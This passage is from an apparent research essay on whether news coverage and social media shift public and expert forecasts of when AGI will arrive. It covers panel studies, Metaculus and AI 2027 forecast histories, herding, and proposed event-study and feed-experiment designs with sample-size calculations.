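| Effect on society, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

Dubèl and colleagues conclude that there was no moral panic, and that people came to expect a slightly smaller and more positive effect over time. But on average, people came to expect a larger and worse effect between the first two rounds. In the following months, the expected size of the effect barely changed, while the pessimism faded.

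The model misses that early change because it adjusts for each person's previous answer, which nobody had in the first round. The spring dip coincided with the release of GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which may have caused it. It could also have come from the many people who had only just heard of ChatGPT and may have been warier than those who knew of it first. The shift was only a quarter of a point and mostly disappeared by August.

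### Why the Dutch design is stronger

The Dutch measure of exposure combines how often respondents said they used each outlet with the researchers' own count of AI articles. Respondents didn't have to remember seeing AI stories, which is harder than reporting how often they use an outlet. The coverage also came before the answers, so the answers can't have caused it.

The design also accounts better for people's interest in AI. Brewer and colleagues asked how often people followed technology news, which is partly a measure of interest in technology. Most people who read *Trouw* or visit NU.nl do so for other reasons and come across news about ChatGPT along the way. The Dutch model also adjusted for general optimism about technology, which predicted a more positive view of ChatGPT much better than the tone of the news did (0.13 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.04). These differences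 may be one reason the American panel found an effect on attitudes and the Dutch one didn't, although the panels used different questions in different years.

The Dutch result does not rule out a small effect. The estimate for positive coverage was 0.04 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.03, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.10. Cultivation theory predicts slow change, and an effect of 0.04 every few months could add up. The effects of positive, neutral and negative coverage are also hard to separate, because people who read more news see more of all three.

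The researchers asked about outlet use only once, at the start of the study, and could not check which articles people opened. Two readers of the same newspaper got the same score per day of reading, even if one skipped every story about technology. Errors like this would tend to hide an effect on people's views, but the researchers still found an effect on awareness.

### What the panel found about social media

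The Dutch researchers also asked how often people used YouTube, Twitter and TikTok, on a seven-step scale from "never" to "almost all the time". Frequent Twitter users heard about ChatGPT sooner. Each step up the scale raised the odds of having heard of it by about 15%, after adjusting for age, education and news exposure. YouTube use made no significant difference, and TikTok users were, if anything, slower to hear of it.

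None of the three platforms predicted how large or how good people thought ChatGPT's effect would be. This doesn't rule out an influence from feeds, because the researchers asked about general social media use and measured the content of newspapers and news sites but not of feeds. The Twitter result is also only suggestive, since people who keep up with new technology may be more likely both to use Twitter and to have heard of ChatGPT elsewhere.

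Extending the Dutch method to feeds would be difficult because researchers would have to record each person's feed separately instead of collecting one set of articles for everyone. Even a complete recording would not fully separate the feed's influence from the person's existing interest in AI. Suppose someone tries a new chatbot in May and is impressed. In June they click on a few posts about AI, and their feed starts to show them more. By July they expect AGI five years sooner than they did in April. The recording would show an increase in AI posts just before they changed their mind, but the chatbot may have caused both.

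## Do forecasts of AGI follow the online conversation?

Pollsters ask the public about AGI too rarely to show whether a single viral post changed when people expect it to arrive. Some forecasters publish their estimates and revise them often enough for a researcher to compare the timing of the revisions with what people were discussing online. But these forecasters follow AI far more closely than the public does, so their reactions may not be typical.

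### What the crowd has predicted

On Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and change it later. About 1,900 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question written by Barnett (2020). To count, a single system must pass a two-hour conversation test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, and it must meet several other conditions, including one that involves robotics. Anthony (2020) wrote an easier question about "weakly general" AI that has no robotics condition.

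The table uses saved copies of the Metaculus pages, one of them from Longterm Wiki, so some of the dates in the first column are approximate. The 2020 figure comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

| When | General AI, median | General AI, middle half of the forecast | Weakly general AI, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | – | – |
| Late 2024 | – | – | 11 December 2026 |
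| Early 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | – |
| Mid-2025 | – | – | 2 May 2027 |
| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 | – | 15 August 2027 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | – |
| Spring 2026 | September 2032 | – | 11 April 2028 |
| Mid-2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 3 September 2027 |
| After 10 November 2026 | 15 April 2030 | – | – |

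The median forecast date for general AI moved three and a half years later after early 2025, then moved back to only eleven days later than the early 2025 median.

The forecast also moves in ordinary weeks. In October 2025, the predicted date shifted earlier by four months in less than three weeks. During that time, Kevin Weil posted his false claim about the Erdős problems, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Either statement might explain the change, but so might a few dozen forecasters updating old entries.

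Between October 2025 and spring 2026, the forecast date for general AI moved about a year earlier, while the date for weakly general AI moved eight months later. Both dates should have moved in the same direction if forecasters were simply following the mood of their social media feeds. The forecast for weakly general AI, the easier question, may depend more on whether anyone runs the required tests.

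Prediction markets add little evidence here. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question, but has few traders and uses play money. In spring 2026 it gave an expected year of 2036, which isn't directly comparable with a Metaculus median of 2032 because it is an average, and a few very late dates can pull an average upwards. Markets with few traders are also the easiest to move, and the RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, warns that traders with a stake in AI companies may try to move such prediction markets to influence what people believe about timelines.

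### Surveys of experts

Repeated surveys of experts use larger and better-defined samples, but they are too infrequent to date a change to a particular week. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI could do every job moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT was released and widely discussed between the two surveys, so nobody can tell whether the product or the discussion changed the researchers' minds.

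The review also describes an older pattern, in which forecasters put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked. The evidence for this pattern is limited, and the Metaculus crowd's median forecast, now less than four years away, no longer fits it.

Experts can also be too cautious. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 30% or less, while another quarter put it at 81% or more. AI solved one in November 2026, when it proved the Riemann hypothesis. An expert whom social media had made too optimistic would have done well on that question.

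### The authors of *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published the most detailed record of how their AGI forecasts changed. They co-wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario behind the popular 80,000 Hours video. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter standard than Metaculus uses. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians up to January 2026, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts both medians about a year and a half earlier.

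| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Both men moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, just as the Metaculus crowd did. They had reasons that don't involve social media. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their scenario against events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they predicted. By July 2026 they had raised that estimate to 75%.

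News coverage made the delay look bigger than it was. AI 2027 gave 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, but its authors' medians were later because they put more than half of the probability on the years after 2027. In January 2026, several newspapers compared that most likely year with the output of a new model, which used Lifland's settings by default, not Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, not to 2034 as some headlines reported. A researcher who took forecast dates from news stories would therefore record a much larger change than actually occurred.

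### November 2026

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Less than three months later, they changed their timelines greatly.

The main reason was a report that METR published on 5 November, after eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. According to 凤凰网, METR estimated that scores on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR also guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

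These figures imply that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive forecast in August had given such a large effect by November less than a 4% chance. On 10 November they all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" (the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones) would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

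Other forecasters soon followed. On 13 November, Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would be as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had thought this was most of a decade away. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, put the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows down.

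These forecasts are not independent. Patel cites the same METR report and thanks Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, for help with the essay. Patel also gives his own reasons, especially how fast AI had advanced in mathematics.

The professional forecasters also relied partly on authority, as the public does, because they had to take some of METR's findings on trust. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the speed-up, but the public version of its report leaves out the specific evidence.

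Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of them were correcting an old mistake. He asks what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their pace. If he is right, METR persuaded people whom the companies had not, because they trusted it more. But METR had also measured something that outsiders couldn't, so its report did more than repeat the companies' claims. Mowshowitz gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a bit less than even odds, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

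Some forecasters still expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disagreements about AGI often come more from different assumptions about how technology develops over the long run than from technical facts. That would help explain why one report could greatly change some forecasts and leave others far apart.

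The Metaculus median moved less than these forecasts, coming forward by about seven months between mid-2026 and the latest copy. Some of that change may have happened before METR published anything. Many of the 1,900 forecasters may not have returned to the question, or they may have already expected faster progress.

### A new model changes both

In February 2026, Matt Shumer's essay "Something Big Is Happening" got tens of millions of views. By April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their median forecasts for AGI a year and a half earlier. Marking the essay on a chart of their forecasts would make it look as if the essay had persuaded them.

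But Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models on 5 February, only days before the essay, and Shumer and the forecasters were both looking at what the latest models could do. AI Futures Project's listed reasons for the April change include new measurements of how long a task AI can complete and how impressive Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was, but not Shumer's essay. The forecasts would probably have changed by a similar amount without the essay.

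The main difficulty with comparing forecasts and online talk is that new models affect both. People post about a new model and forecasters revise their estimates, so the two will move together even if no forecaster reads a post. According to the RAND review, prediction markets often move quickly towards shorter timelines after a major model release.

Forecasts can also influence the online conversation. On 11 November, Kokotajlo shared his team's new forecast on X and wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger. News sites then covered the post, and Metaculus now lists the forecast among the factors that could affect its AGI question. A count of that week's posts about short timelines would mostly measure reactions to a forecast that had already changed.

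Forecasters' stated reasons aren't conclusive either. People don't always know what influenced them, and someone who cares about their reputation would rather credit a measurement than a viral thread. Written reasons are still useful because forecasters sometimes admit to less flattering influences.

### Herding

In mid-2024, Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2038 to 2035. He thinks this was at least partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021, by contrast, he had discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought the field attracted those who expect AGI soon.

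Forecasters herd when they move towards one another's estimates instead of relying on their own evidence. The gap between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians shrank from 31 years in 2021 to 11 in January 2024 and 3 in April 2025, mostly because Lifland changed his estimate. Herding could explain this, but so could several years of strong evidence that Kokotajlo had been closer to the truth. They also built a forecasting model together, which gave them the same data.

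Herding makes the average forecast less reliable, and people trust that average because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose four forecasters privately expect AGI in 2029, 2033, 2041 and 2045, so their average is 2037. If the first shares their forecast and the others each move halfway towards it, the forecasts become 2029, 2031, 2035 and 2037. The average is now 2033, and the range has shrunk from 16 years to 8, so the group looks more certain although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

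Large numbers of forecasters don't solve the problem. If each forecast is typically wrong by *s* years, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of the average of *n* forecasts is

typical error = *s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

If *s* is 10 years and forecasters' errors are independent, the average of 100 forecasts would typically be off by 1 year. If the correlation between their errors is 0.25, the average would typically be off by 5.1 years, about the same as with four independent forecasters. Increasing the number of forecasters to 1,900 would reduce the error only to 5.0 years.

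Forecasters who use the same methods can make similar errors without copying each other. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to a law of accelerating progress, and in 1909 predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Anyone else who extrapolated from the same curve would have made much the same mistake without having heard of Adams.

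People often describe their views on AGI by comparing them with someone else's. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed their forecast between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at the numbers again, they decided it was close to Lifland's, and added that their views weren't very stable. Such comparisons are useful shorthand, but they make it easy to adopt a forecast close to a famous one without checking how one arrived at it.

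Metaculus could measure herding directly by hiding the current median from a random half of the people answering the AGI question for the first time and showing it to the rest. If those who saw the median gave answers much closer to it, the difference would measure how much they were following the crowd. Hiding the median from some users for a few minutes would take little effort and do no obvious harm.

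### How to run an event study

An event study compares forecasts just before and just after a dated event. To measure the effect of online talk this way, researchers have to account for new models, which also change forecasts. They could do this in five steps.

1. **Choose posts that contain no new evidence about what AI can do.** Weil's post would not qualify, because people who believed it thought they had learned about a new ability. Coxon's thread comes closer, although what insiders believe is also evidence of a kind. The best candidates are old forecasts that go viral again, like the one from January 2026 that a news site presented as new in October. Researchers should choose the posts by a fixed rule, such as every post about AGI timing with more than 5 million views. The people who decide whether a post contains new evidence should not know how the forecasts moved afterwards.

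2. **Fix the time window in advance.** With a window of three weeks, other news will get in. With one of three hours, most forecasters won't have seen the post. Dario Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's thread, so a study of the thread would need a window of three days or less. Researchers who try several windows and report the most striking one will find effects that don't exist.

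3. **Build a comparison series.** This estimates how the AGI forecast would have moved without the post. A good choice is a forecast that responds to new models but not to talk, such as a Metaculus question about the highest score on some AI test. (The question about ARC-AGI-2 scores before 2027 would no longer work, because its median reached 96.5% in mid-2026 and had little room left to rise.) Suppose the AGI median moves 40 days earlier, and the comparison series suggests that it would have moved 25 days earlier anyway. The post's estimated effect is then 40 − 25 = 15 days.

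4. **Test for earlier movement.** If the forecast was already moving before the post appeared, something else probably started the change. Anyone who wanted to credit Patel's essay with shortening timelines in November 2026 would have to show that the forecasts had not begun to move on the 5th, when METR published its report, or on the 10th, when the *AI 2027* authors published theirs.

5. **Repeat the calculation on ordinary dates.** The AGI median moved by about four months in under three weeks in October 2025, or roughly 20 days for every three. A change of 15 days after a viral post would therefore be unremarkable.

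The last step suggests that researchers can't learn much from one post and will need to average over many. If the median typically moves by 20 days in a three-day window for unrelated reasons, the average over 25 posts has a standard error of 20 ÷ √25 = 4 days. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 11 days (2.8 × 4). The windows couldn't overlap, so collecting 25 posts could take a year or more.

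An event study of this kind is cheap to run and raises few ethical problems, since the forecasts are already public. But it measures how forecasters react, not the public. It also can't show which forecasters saw the post, and a post that persuades people over months would appear to have no effect.

### Why ordinary polls are too small

Researchers could run the same kind of study on the public by polling people before and after a viral post. The trouble is the number of people they would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change between two separate polls, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each poll must be about

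*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ change²

Here *p* is the share of people who give a certain answer, such as "AGI will arrive by 2035". The 1.96 comes from the significance level, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the change. If about half of people give that answer and the change is 3 percentage points, each poll needs 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,360 people. The polls around Coxon's thread sampled roughly 2,000 people each.

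Even a 3-point change is a lot to expect from one post. Suppose a post reaches 10% of adults and raises the share of them who expect AGI by 2035 by 10 points, which would be a very large effect. The national figure would rise by only 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. Because halving the size of a change quadruples the sample needed to detect it, detecting a 1-point rise takes about 39,200 people per poll, or 78,400 interviews in all.

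Interviewing the same people twice reduces the number of people needed, because differences between people no longer add noise. In the Annenberg survey, the correlation between a person's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64. If answers about AGI were equally stable, researchers would need 39,200 × (1 − 0.64) ≈ 14,100 people, each interviewed twice. Answers about AGI are probably less stable, since so few people have a settled timeline.

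Knowing who saw the post would help far more. Researchers could then look for a 10-point difference between the people who saw it and those who didn't, instead of a 1-point change in the whole country. A sample of about 2,200 people, including 220 who had seen the post, would be enough. But the people who saw it were probably already more interested in AI, so researchers would need random assignment to show that the post changed their minds.

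### Panels that donate their feeds

In one possible study, researchers would record the feeds of a few thousand volunteers and ask them every month when they expect AGI. The researchers could then count how many posts each person saw predicting that AGI will arrive soon, late or never, without relying on anyone's memory. They would also get a first measurement of how often claims about AGI appear in feeds.

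People's existing interest in AI would still be a problem, but researchers could partly address it by comparing pairs of people who follow the same accounts and use X equally often, where only one happened to open it on the evening a post spread widely. Across many such pairs, the difference in exposure would be closer to random.

The main cost is paying people to stay in the study. At a hypothetical $10 a month each, 3,000 participants would cost $360,000 a year, before staff and software. People who agree to share their feeds may be less concerned about privacy than most, or more interested in research. A browser extension would also miss what they see on their phones, where recording is harder and more intrusive.

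Privacy is the hardest ethical problem, because a feed contains posts by friends who never agreed to take part. The software could reduce the harm by filtering the feed on the participant's device and sending researchers only public posts about AI. Participants should also be able to look through the data and delete anything before it leaves their device.

### Extensions that rerank posts about AI

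Randomly assigning people to different feeds would keep their existing interests from skewing the results. Researchers have already used browser extensions to move hostile political posts up or down on X, and the same method would work for posts about AGI. One group would see more posts predicting AGI soon, another would see more posts predicting it late or never, and a third would keep its normal feed.

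The second group lets researchers compare people who saw the same number of posts about AI but with opposite messages. If only the first group had an altered feed, any effect might come from seeing more about AI in general rather than from the predictions.

This design would show most clearly how a change in ranking affects the people whose feeds change. It would need about 1,100 people per group, or 3,300 in total, to detect an effect as large as the political one on X. If posts about AGI are rare, the extension may have too few to move. If someone sees 100 posts a day on a computer and one is about AGI, doubling that number would add only about 30 AGI posts a month. Recruiting people who already see a lot about AI would solve this, but the result might not apply to anyone else.

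The software is expensive to maintain because it can stop working whenever X changes its website. A language model also has to classify every post quickly enough that the user doesn't notice a delay, and it will misclassify some sarcastic predictions.

Researchers would be trying to change what people believe about the future, and some participants might act on those beliefs, for example by dropping out of a degree. Consent forms can say that the extension will reorder posts about technology without saying in which direction. The extension should use only real posts that X might have shown the person anyway. At the end, the researchers should tell participants what they changed and show them the full range of expert forecasts. They should also ask about distress during the study and let people leave without losing their payment.

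### Random suggestions of whom to follow

The political experiment on X suggested that the algorithm's effect lasted because people had started to follow new accounts. To test this for AGI, researchers could randomly assign each participant to follow five accounts from one of three groups: people who expect AGI soon, people who expect it late or never, or scientists who rarely mention AI. They would ask participants about their AGI timelines before the study, after a month and after six months.

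This design works on phones as well as computers, because following an account changes a person's feed on every device. It is the cheapest of the three designs that track or change what people see, because it needs no special software. It also captures indirect effects, such as the algorithm recommending similar accounts to people who follow the first five.

Not everyone will follow the suggestions. Suppose 40% do, nobody else follows those accounts, and the average timeline of everyone who received the suggestions becomes 0.6 years shorter than in the comparison group. If the suggestions affected only the people who followed them, those people's timelines shortened by an average of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 years. Researchers would also need 1 ÷ 0.4² = 6.25 times as many people as they would if everyone followed the suggestions, so 1,100 per group becomes about 6,900.

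The result would also be harder to interpret than one from a reranking extension. A person who expects AGI soon may also post about politics, investments and their children, and these other posts could affect how followers see them. Giving each participant a random selection from many accounts on each side would prevent one charismatic commentator from determining the result.

Researchers would be giving real commentators new followers, some of whom might later pay for a newsletter. A few thousand more would hardly matter to someone with 300,000 subscribers, but they could transform a small account, so the study should avoid small ones. Researchers also can't control what the accounts post during those six months. They would need to watch for dangerous advice or harassment and tell participants to unfollow if it appeared. When the study ends, they should remind participants which accounts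 they followed for it. Otherwise some people will keep reading those accounts, and being influenced by them, for years after researchers stop measuring the effects.
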